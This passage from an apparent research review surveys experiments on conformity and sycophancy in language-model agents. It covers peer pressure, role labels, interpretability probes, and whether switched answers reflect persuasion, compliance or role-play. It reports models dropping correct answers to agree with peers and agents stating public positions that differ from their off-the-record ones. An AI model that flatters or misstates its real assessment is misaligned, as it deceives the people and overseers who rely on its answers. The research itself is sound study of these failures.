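Four peers thus had about one and a half to two times the effect of one. Four independent witnesses should count for far more than that, but four AI assistants may well share their mistakes. When the models abandoned an answer, they switched to the option the peers had named more than four-fifths of the time, so confusion alone does not explain the changes.

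The type of question mattered more than the number of peers. One wrong peer reversed more answers on SimpleQA than four did on MMLU. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, models switched less where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92. Model size had no clear effect. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models switch when they cannot check the answer themselves. Some of the original answers were also lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of the MMLU answers that one wrong peer had not changed.

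In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, the effect of the number of wrong jurors depended on the role label. With three jurors arguing for the wrong answer and one for the right one, Llama switched its answer on 13% of questions when the jury appeared in a user turn and on 60% when it appeared in Llama's own turns. With all four wrong, the rates were 80% and 98%. The pattern was the same with juries of five and six. Llama switched on most questions only if the jury was unanimous when it appeared in a user turn, but a clear majority was enough in Llama's own turns.

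Nearly all of these models are small or old. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six frontier models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. (In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer.) The models had to fill a blank in one of ten sentences, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". Each model did this 100 times, to show which words it favored. It then chose among two words and two fillers, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked whichever of the two words it chose less often.

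When the participants picked another word that the model often used, one participant raised that word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Most of the increase came by the fifth participant. With ten participants, the average shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The group also moved the models 30 points toward words they had never written if those words were close in meaning to their favorite, but did not move them toward words with distant meanings.

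Frontier models can therefore be influenced by what others say, but these were choices between words that fit about equally well, so going along with someone else's choice had no downside. The zero for distant words is also less informative than it looks. Multiplying the odds by four raises a probability from 50% to 80%, but from 0.1% to only 0.4%, and that small a change would be hard to detect in 100 trials.

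### What carries over to a conversation between two agents?

The switch rates in most of these experiments are probably higher than they would be in a real conversation. Hussain and Nielbo, Kumarappan and Mujoo, Soffer and colleagues, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou all gave the model a prompt that included the question and the peers' answers but not the model's own earlier answer. Two agents in dialogue can normally see their own earlier answers, and in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, seeing its earlier answer made Gemma 3 much harder to sway.

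A scripted peer also never changes its position, whereas a live partner that hears an objection can withdraw a mistaken claim or find a better argument for it. None of these designs measures the net effect of those two possibilities. Batra and colleagues' peers did respond to one another, but they were copies of one small model, and in the debates each agent heard from two of them. Only their tests of status and track record used a single peer, which sent just one message.

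How far one model persuades a different model also varies a great deal from pair to pair. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) estimated that Gemini 3.1 had a clear positive effect on Gemma 4 31B in two experiments and a negative one in a third. In that third experiment, seven pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini as the receiver showed no effect. An average switch rate is therefore a poor predictor for any given pair.

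Finally, the peers in these studies answered a question that the model could also see and had usually already got right. Agents that divide up a task mostly tell each other things that the listener cannot see. Robot B cannot see the kitchen table, so it is more like a model facing a SimpleQA question than an MMLU one. B is likely to accept most of A's reports, and it should if they are mostly true. The findings about labels are more likely to carry over to such agents, because every message between agents has a role label and either includes or omits the sender's name, whatever its content.

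## What happens inside a model that reads a partner's claim?

When robot B reads "the apple is on the kitchen table", the sentence passes through the layers of its network one after another. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in several of the experiments below, has 32. Each layer adds two things to the residual stream at every token position:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information to each position by taking a weighted sum over earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and earlier research suggests that it supplies many of the facts a model has memorized. A's message can therefore affect B's answer only if attention carries information from the message to later positions. That information may go directly to the position where the answer begins or pass through positions in between.

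Researchers can read and alter these states only if they have the model's weights, so the experiments used open models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models usually chose from fixed options or gave one short answer, and most of the claims they read were scripted. Frontier models, or agents that argue at length with a live partner, may process claims differently.

### Where the answer changes

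On its own, Llama-3.1-8B answers the Kant question with "a good will", but it switches to "right action" after three other models argue for it. Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where in the network the change happens. They ran the model on the question alone (the clean run) and on the question with the other models' arguments (the pressured run). They then took the clean run's state at one layer, at the position just before the answer letter, copied it into the same place in the pressured run, and ran the remaining layers.

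If the right answer stays unlikely after a patch at layer 12, the later layers must have brought in the jury's influence again, since its arguments are still in the context. If a patch at layer 18 brings the right answer back, the layers after it do little further damage. Over 400 questions, the jury lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. The patches had these effects:

| Layer of the patch | Probability regained | Share of the loss |
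|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and above | about 0.74 | about 97% |

So most of the damage at the answer position arises in layers 14 to 18. The layer where recovery begins is more informative than the final 97% recovery, because the last layer's state at this position determines the answer. Copying in a clean state there would restore the clean answer whatever had caused the switch.

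Kumarappan and Mujoo also patched the attention and MLP outputs separately. Patching in clean attention output regained 0.23 at layer 14 and 0.55 at layer 17, while clean MLP output had no measurable effect at any of the five layers. This suggests that the jury changes what information attention carries from the context to the answer position, rather than which facts the model retrieves there. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

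Finding where an effect arises in a network does not explain how the network produces it. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether a site's effect holds when another site also changes. In 171 of their 185 runs on three models, a predicted interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible when they patched both sites together. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that attention in layers 14 and 17 reads the jury's consensus and suppresses the model's normal reasoning, but their patches support the location better than they support this explanation.

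They also trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct letter in clean runs, then applied it unchanged to the pressured ones. With four options, chance is 25%. At the final layer, the probe scored 18.75% when the jury appeared in a user turn and 1.5% when it appeared in Llama's own turns. For the Kant question, it predicted "right action" with 81% confidence. Noise alone would have left the score near chance, so a lower score means that the wrong answer has replaced the right one in the state the probe reads. But the probe read the position where Llama was about to write a letter, so it may have detected little more than which letter was coming. Information about the right answer could have survived at other positions.

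Already at layer 13, another classifier could use the states to predict fairly well which questions would make Llama switch to the named jury's answer (an AUC of 0.82).

### The path from the message to the answer

Patching the answer position does not show which text had influenced it. Batra and colleagues approached this from the other end, by preventing the model from reading its peers' messages. A transformer converts attention scores into weights that sum to 1, and a score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero. The researchers set the scores for the disagreeing peers' messages to minus infinity in every attention layer, for every later position. They measured the result with the adoption margin m:

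share removed = (m normal − m blocked) / (m normal − m filler).

In the filler run, neutral text of the same length replaced those messages. A share of 100% therefore means that blocking the messages had the same effect as replacing them with filler. Blocking removed 132% of the peers' effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 117% in Gemma-4-E4B and 80% in Qwen3.5-9B.

A share can exceed 100% because blocking can push the margin below its level in the filler run. Suppose robot B's margin is +0.54 after it reads A's report and −0.85 when filler replaces the report. If blocking lowers the margin to −1.30, the share is 1.84/1.39, or 132%. One possible reason is that filler still receives some attention, whereas with blocking all the attention goes to the rest of the context, including B's own earlier answer. Batra and colleagues count any share above 100% as the whole effect.

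Qwen3.5-9B uses ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. Blocking attention does not affect this summary, so the remaining fifth of the peers' effect probably traveled through it. The evidence for this route is limited because Qwen3.5-9B is the only one of the three models with recurrent layers, but a tool that monitored only attention could miss part of a partner's influence.

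Most of the influence reached the answer indirectly. When the researchers stopped only the answer position from reading the messages, in every attention layer, they removed just 20% to 30% of the effect, approximately, so positions in between must have read the messages and passed the result on. This is compatible with Kumarappan and Mujoo's results, since the answer position could have picked up the jury's view in layers 14 to 18 from later text, such as the statement that all three models agreed.

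The timing depends on the task. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer from a tool or user. They patched either the position of the claimed number or the position of the model's answer. The claimed number's position had more influence on the result in early layers, until the answer position overtook it at 79% of the network's depth in Llama-3.1-8B (around layer 25 of 32) and 81% in Qwen3-8B. This is much later than Kumarappan and Mujoo's window, perhaps because choosing one of four listed letters requires less processing than producing a number.

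Llama accepted a number 86% of the time when it was proposed as the answer to the current question, but only 33% of the time when the same clause gave it as the answer to an unrelated problem. Llama was therefore not simply copying any number it had just read. The number's role as a proposed answer to the current question mattered, which is close to Stalnaker's idea of an assertion as a proposal.

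### Suppressing the right answer or promoting the wrong one

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the jury mainly suppresses the model's normal reasoning and does not switch on a separate mechanism for agreeing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Features that respond to humanities questions weakened under pressure, while others strengthened, including some that respond to statements of consensus. On 50 questions, the researchers reset the features that had changed most to their clean averages:

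| Features reset | Probability of the jury's answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that had strengthened | −2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Those that had weakened | −15.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Both | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |

Restoring the weakened features reduced the jury's influence far more than removing the strengthened ones did, which is the main evidence for suppression. But the correct answer barely recovered, and most of the probability lost by the jury's option went to the other two wrong options. If Llama normally used these features to find the right answer, restoring them should have helped the correct answer recover more. Suppression alone also does not explain why Llama chose the jury's option over the other wrong ones.

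In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic problems, promotion of the claimed answer was nine times larger than suppression of the correct one. Showing Llama-3.1-8B a wrong number improved that number's rank among the possible next tokens by a factor of roughly a thousand, while the correct number's rank changed little. But the two prompts in each comparison seem to have differed only in which wrong number they showed, so the comparison would not show any suppression of the correct answer that was equal in both. The two studies also used different tasks, so a jury's arguments may well both promote the claimed answer and suppress the correct one.

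Kawada and Kellis also measured how a claim combines with the answer the model already favored. Their formula is

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + boost for the claimed answer,

where the odds compare the claimed answer with the correct one. This is Grether's model from earlier, with w in the role of α, and Bayes' rule requires w = 1. Across nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its own earlier leaning too little weight. The weight was lower when the claim came as a tool result than when it came from a user. That fits Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that Llama gave way more often to arguments in a tool result.

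A model's earlier leaning still affected which errors it accepted. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong numbers 6% of the time. It would probably have given its usual wrong answer in some of those cases anyway. But two agents with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so each is likely to find the other's errors unusually convincing.

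### Do models learn this from human preferences?

Researchers often attribute sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, to training on human preferences. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested whether that also explains giving way to a jury. They compared instruction-tuned models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text, across four model families and three ways of presenting the jury. They used questions that both versions could answer alone. The base models switched answers at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B with the jury in its own turns, the base model switched on 92% of questions and the tuned model on 38%. Both exceptions involved Mistral models, and the base model still switched on 58% and 96% of questions.

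Later training is therefore not the main cause of these switches, and sometimes reduces them. But a base model may be predicting the text rather than deferring to the speakers. If three speakers in a text have just agreed on an answer, a model that predicts text well will assign a high probability to the next line repeating it, whether or not it is true.

A model's susceptibility to different kinds of pressure may come from different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already tend to agree with a claim in the prompt, but largely keep their answers when someone challenges them without giving a reason or an alternative. Tuned versions changed their answers more often after such challenges. A partner's "the answer is X" may therefore work through a tendency learned in pretraining, and "are you sure?" through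 one that later training strengthened. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also traces sycophancy mainly to pretraining and to fine-tuning on example responses, with a secondary role for preference training.

Tuning still changes the mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A line fitted across the early heads suggests that their effects were about a third larger in the tuned model. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the tuned model were more than twice as strong there as in the base model, but this exaggerates the difference because those heads were selected for being strong after tuning. Tuning also changes which questions a model gives way on. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined 741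 checkpoints (versions of models saved at different stages of training) and found that the questions a base model gives way on predict little about which ones the released model will give way on.

### Why neighboring statements affect a model's answers

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how learning to predict text could make a model sensitive to the truth of what it has just read. In many models, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, though nobody trained the models to make this distinction. Making it would help them predict text if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

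They then trained a very small transformer on invented facts. Each example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, much like "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Seeing whether the first pair is true helps the network predict the second. With many possible attributes, the saving is

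H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits per example.

Learning whether an example is true provides an average of 1 bit of information when half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network learned to separate true from false. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but this separation appeared only after about 7,500.

The network produced this signal by comparing the attribute it read with the one it remembered. It added the two with opposite signs, so they canceled if they matched, and a true statement left a shorter vector than a false one. The next step rescaled every vector to the same length, which magnified what remained of a short vector. After a true statement, the network was therefore more confident in the next fact it remembered than after a false one, which left its prediction more spread out.

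Llama-3-8B behaved similarly on real facts. It assigned the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues could raise the probability again by shifting the model's internal states in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones. They present their small network as one way such a signal could arise and do not claim that large models compute it the same way. In the small network, "truth" means only agreement with what usually appears about a subject in the training data.

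If this account is right, false claims from robot A could make B less accurate on unrelated questions, even if B accepts none of them. The account may also help explain why, in the experiment by Weng and colleagues, models whose peers had been wrong in earlier rounds got questions wrong that they could answer correctly alone.

### "My partner says so" and "it is so"

To use A's reports sensibly, B has to distinguish what A says or believes from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*) used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." to examine how models make this distinction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters usually answered correctly both when asked what Anna thinks and when asked what is true, though base models needed a few worked examples first.

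The researchers searched for the smallest part of the model's internal state that they could copy from one text to another to change the color in the answer. They found a small set of directions that acts as a "slot" for the color. Directions they had trained to control answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of the effect in three models. So the part of the state that determines the color does not itself mark the color as a belief or a fact.

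A different part of the state, at the end of the question, selects which color the model reports. Steele and colleagues copied this part from a text describing someone's belief about another object, which had a different color. The model then switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it to be, and never gave the other object's color. When the researchers removed this part from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero.

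A probe on the color word could still identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The model had that information at the word, but the part that controlled the color in the answer did not depend on it. Similarly, finding that robot B's internal state records "A said this" would not show that B treats the content as a claim rather than a fact.

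The texts also gave the models the truth, and when the question mentioned neither belief nor reality, the models usually answered with the real color. The experiment does not test a model that has only another agent's report, as Robot B often does. If B has no other information about where the apple is, it could give the same answer when asked where A thinks the apple is and when asked where the apple really is.

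In a related test, which is closer to what common ground requires, a model reads that Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model then has to work out what color Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion parameters did not do this reliably, but three with about 7 billion did. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. An agent can therefore work out what someone believes from a description of what they saw, at least in a two-step story.

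### Checking a claim and using it

An agent may be able to recognize a false claim and still rely on it. Suppose a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. Checking only the last digit would miss this error, though it would catch an answer of 138. Redoing the sum would catch both. Kawada and Kellis tested separately whether models could solve a problem, whether they could check a proposed answer, and whether they used that answer when it came from a user or tool.

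The clearest results came from logic puzzles in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. When twelve models could write out their work, they rejected 73% to 100% of the invalid solutions. Yet when a user or tool suggested those same rejected solutions, the models gave them as their answers 93% to 100% of the time. Both rates were 100% for Qwen3-32B.

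When the models had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance, so they may have needed to write out the check to know the result. If so, a model that answered the puzzle without writing out the check had no verdict to ignore. Weak models also had few alternatives on these puzzles. Ministral-3B, for example, could solve only 2.6% of them alone.

Tasks in physics and molecular biology gave more varied results. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the checks were informative, models used between 42% and 99% of the answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of them. Rejecting an answer measurably reduced its use only in the task where checking was easiest. Most models hardly reasoned before answering, even when they had room to. The exception, Gemma-4-31B, used 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer briefly. When it could reason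 first, it used 45% in the third of cases where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most.

A model's internal state can also contain the result of a check that the model doesn't appear to use. In the arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis trained probes to tell whether a wrong number had the correct last digit. The probes scored 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 with shuffled labels. The researchers then pushed each model's internal state along the direction that separated the two kinds of wrong number. Over the range of pushes, Gemma's acceptance of the suggested numbers rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed, even when they pushed at other layers. Llama's internal state distinguished the two kinds of number at least as clearly as Gemma's, but they found no sign that Llama used the distinction when it chose an answer.

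## Has the model changed its mind or only its answer?

Robot B first said that the apple was in the bedroom. After reading robot A's message, it says "kitchen". There are three ways to read this switch:

- Persuasion: A's message changed what B treats as true, so B now expects to find the apple in the kitchen.
- Compliance: B gives the answer that A proposed but still represents the bedroom as correct. In Stalnaker's terms, it accepts the claim without believing it.
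- Role-play: the conversation has put B in a role, such as that of a teammate who shares A's view, and "the apple is in the kitchen" counts as true within that role.

The readings predict different behavior when A stops watching or B's role changes:

| Test | Persuasion | Compliance | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| B answers where A can't read it | Kitchen | Bedroom | Kitchen |
| B searches where A can't see it | Kitchen | Bedroom | Kitchen |
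| Researchers read B's internal state | Favors the kitchen | Favors the bedroom | Favors the kitchen while the role lasts |
| B gets a new role but keeps A's report | Kitchen | Bedroom | May return to the bedroom |

A private question can therefore reveal compliance, but only a change of role can separate persuasion from role-play.

A model sometimes changes its answer when it reconsiders a question, even without seeing its peers' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,436 cases in which GPT-4o changed its answer after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. In 55% of these cases, the model also changed its answer when it reconsidered the question alone, though not always to the same answer. Only 39% met a strict test of conformity, which required the model to keep its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopt a peer's answer after seeing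 it.

### A premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined agents' internal states at the moment they gave in to their peers. They first tried to read the letter an agent had originally chosen on a multiple-choice question from its state just before it answered. To check the method, they had a coordinator order the agent to report a different letter whatever it thought. The readout ranked the agent's own choice first in none of 1,000 cases, so it could not detect compliance even when the researchers knew the agent was complying.

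The researchers turned to two-hop questions, which require an unspoken middle step. For example, an agent is asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. It must get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all say "Rome", and a moderator asks the agent again. If it now says "Rome", the researchers check whether Spain is still represented in its residual stream just before it answers. They used only the 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595 facts for which the model could complete both steps and answer the whole question.

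To read the middle step, they used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older method, the logit lens, treats the state at an earlier layer as if it were the final one and converts it directly into scores for possible next tokens, although earlier layers may store information in a different form. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. Researchers measure how small changes to the state at one layer alter the final state and average the results over many texts, which gives a matrix J. Then

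scores = W × norm(J × h),

where h is the state at that layer, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that converts the final state into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later.

Models use at least some of what this lens shows. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

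Ni and Zou measured the share of layers in which the original middle step was among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same share for an unrelated control. If Spain was in the top 100 in six of eight layers and the control country in none, that answer would score 0.75.

Ni and Zou also preregistered the study. Before collecting each model's test data, they committed to the layers, question categories and hypotheses, which they had chosen using other facts. Researchers who picked a layer afterwards could easily mistake noise for a signal. For Qwen3.6-27B, the original rule for choosing layers selected only a layer near the output, so they wrote a new rule before the test. This did not inflate the main result, since the score was higher in the rejected layer.

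The results for three peers were:

| Model | Switch rate, own answer visible | Switch rate, own answer hidden | Middle-step score after switching, own answer visible | Middle-step score after switching, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

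Agents that gave in still represented their original middle step in three of the four models when their earlier answers were visible. In Llama, the score was above zero but negligible. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 in any model.

These agents might have inferred the middle step from their own earlier answer, since "Madrid" points to Spain. Ni and Zou therefore replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". With the answer hidden, the middle step appeared in all four models, so a model can compute it from the question alone while giving the majority's answer. Hiding the answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's switch rate from 8% to 89%, a much larger change than Kumaran and colleagues saw when they hid Gemma 3's answers. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden, so seeing its own answer does not make every model less likely to switch.

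### What a surviving premise can show

The middle step might be present without affecting what the agent says. To test this, Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state towards the original middle step. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated middle step. For the larger model, the margins of error of the two results meet, and Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results. Pushing towards the original middle step had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although pushing towards the original answer worked in all four models. The middle step may still matter in Gemma in a way this test missed.

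The Qwen results look most like compliance, but a premise can also survive persuasion. A person who remembers that a scientist was born in Hamburg may decide, after three others say the scientist was born in France, that the memory is wrong, even though they still have it. Agents that gave in also represented the middle step behind their peers' answer more than agents that had heard that answer mentioned but kept their own. Ni and Zou do not conclude that the agents had inferred the peers' premise, because this result came from questions in which one answer fits many middle steps. In three of the models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals, such as the Sagrada Familia one.

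Ni and Zou warn that a model can represent a premise without believing it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that for a representation to count as a belief, it should be accurate, coherent with the model's other beliefs and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. The steering experiment offers some evidence that the two Qwen models use their representations of the premise.

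The absence of a premise is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the middle-step score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other three models. An agent that knows what it has to say may never work out its own answer, so a low score does not show that its peers persuaded it.

Several other parts of the study produced negative or uninformative results. Gemma was the only model whose middle step was easier to read when it had answered before. A planned extension to questions whose middle step is a person failed its preliminary checks, so the researchers never ran it. They also let three copies of each model debate freely and took a vote using the answers ranked highest in the agents' internal states. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, this hidden vote was no more accurate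 than a vote on their stated answers for any model. It was more accurate only for Qwen3.6-27B in later rounds, when the stated answers had become much worse for unknown reasons. A hidden premise is therefore not a dependable way to recover the right answer.

The findings can be reconciled with Kumarappan and Mujoo's evidence that a jury's influence overwrites the right answer in Llama's middle layers. A model can compute the step that leads to the right answer while attention brings the jury's answer to the position where the model will respond. In the condition closest to Kumarappan and Mujoo's set-up, where Llama had given no earlier answer, Ni and Zou's middle-step score was 0.39. The failed test with letters also shows that an answer can be undetectable at that position when the agent is only following orders. So we can't infer persuasion from an overwritten answer or compliance from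 a surviving premise.

Most of these switches occurred in response to a group of peers. A single peer that asserted a wrong answer made the agents switch in at most 10% of cases.

### What agents say when their peers cannot see

If agents are complying, they should be more candid in private. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, tested this with pairs of agents in workplace, political and academic settings. In one, they had to decide whether to submit a manuscript. At every turn, each agent gave a public response and an off-the-record one that its partner would never see. When the prompt gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a future grant, its public and private responses took different sides about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% without such a reason. The rate ranged from about 9% for Claude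 Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This pattern fits compliance, and some agents named a career risk as their reason for agreeing in public. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not assume that the off-the-record responses reveal what the model believes. The model can infer what kind of scene it is in from a request for a confidential response, and a model playing a junior researcher may produce private doubts because such characters often have them.

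*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports an even larger gap between private and public views, but its prompts set up that gap. They gave most agents a private objection to a policy, such as a return to the office, and told them that they wanted to fit in. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these agents did not oppose the policy in public. When the prompts omitted the instruction to fit in and the claim that others supported the policy, the rates were still 52% to 92%. The experiment shows that models can portray compliance, but not that they comply when a partner disputes a view they formed themselves.

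With factual questions, the reverse can happen: an agent may privately adopt a claim without endorsing it publicly. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a question while three of them argued for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other seven for its answer in a separate call that its peers could not see. These agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns after hearing the claim, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When they privately adopted the claim but did not endorse it, they usually hedged or talked about something else.

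The private question called for an answer based on both the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so some agents might have been summarizing what they had heard. Huang and colleagues returned to the saved conversations and asked the agents for their own view instead. The agents kept 86% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9% of cases. Hiding which earlier messages were their own made no difference, so a tendency to stay consistent with their public statements does not explain the result.

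The researchers also asked agents what the group had concluded. In 14% of cases, an agent said that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own. Models can thus sometimes distinguish the apparent common ground from their own answer. However, agents kept most of their false answers when asked directly for their own view, which is evidence against simple compliance. This result does not distinguish persuasion from role-play, because the agent still had the same discussion in its context.

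### Conforming for acceptance or for information

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a group. In normative conformity, people go along to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, which tends to produce compliance. In informational conformity, they treat the group's view as evidence, which can persuade them.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated a changed mind from a changed answer by asking a model whether a group should display an apple or a banana, a question with no right answer. They assigned the model a preference for one fruit and told it that its peers preferred the other. The model then voted in either a secret ballot or one that showed its name. It had the same information about its peers' opinions in both cases, so a difference between the ballots should reflect a response to being visible.

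Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was named rather than anonymous. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would affect its performance review or that it would keep working with the same people. Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of these changes. To test informational conformity, the researchers told the models that the peers had inspected the room's wall color and lighting, and five of the six then followed them more often. Most of the models therefore responded both to social pressure and to signs that their peers were informed.

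Bito and colleagues also subtracted Llama-3.1-70B's internal state in the secret-ballot condition from its state in the named one, and did the same for peers with and without knowledge of the room. Up to about layer 25, the two differences pointed in different directions. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different mechanisms, but the prompts also contained different sentences, one about a ballot and the other about a room. Those sentences would probably have produced different internal states even if the model had ignored its peers.

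On factual questions, informational conformity seems to matter more than conformity for approval. Like Hussain and Nielbo, Soffer and colleagues found that models tended to conform most on hard questions, where they most need information. Conformity for approval should also appear on easy questions.

### When the internal "truth" follows the role

Role-play makes it harder to find a model's real view by looking inside it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how a model's internal separation of true from false answers changes during a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They followed each question with "yes" in one run and "no" in another, and recorded the residual stream as the model read that word. They then trained a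 probe on these recordings to predict which answers were correct. The probe gives a direction in the model's internal space, with correct answers further along it than incorrect ones.

Their first probe failed a simple test. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have learned which answer was appropriate, which usually happens to be the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to separate true from false whichever answer the user wanted. They measured how well it did so with

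margin = sum over questions of [score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer].

A negative margin means that the model's representation of the answers has flipped along this direction.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model came to claim that it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed mostly positive for general facts. Gemma's answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

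The most relevant conversation for a pair of agents was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth, following whichever side the model was playing at the time. If the arguments had been steadily persuading the model, its representation should have moved towards one side or settled between them.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play rather than changes in belief. Two other comparisons support this interpretation. Scripts that Gemma had never produced had similar effects to conversations it had taken part in, so the model did not need to arrive at the claims itself. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, even though it contained many false claims. Playing a part in a conversation seems to matter more than reading its content.

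The evidence comes from only a few conversations, most of them unusual. Another model scripted the argument between the two copies and gave each a fixed side, so agents working together on a task might not show the same swings. Whether a model is conscious is also a poor test of factuality, though the chakra conversation avoids that problem. Because the researchers read the internal state after supplying an answer, they could not test whether the direction influences what the model says.

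A flip in a probe's output could reflect either role-play or persuasion. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), when researchers placed false claims in a model's prompt, a probe classified those claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A model that had updated on a reliable report should produce the same result. The rapid swings in the argument are better evidence of role-play than any single flip.

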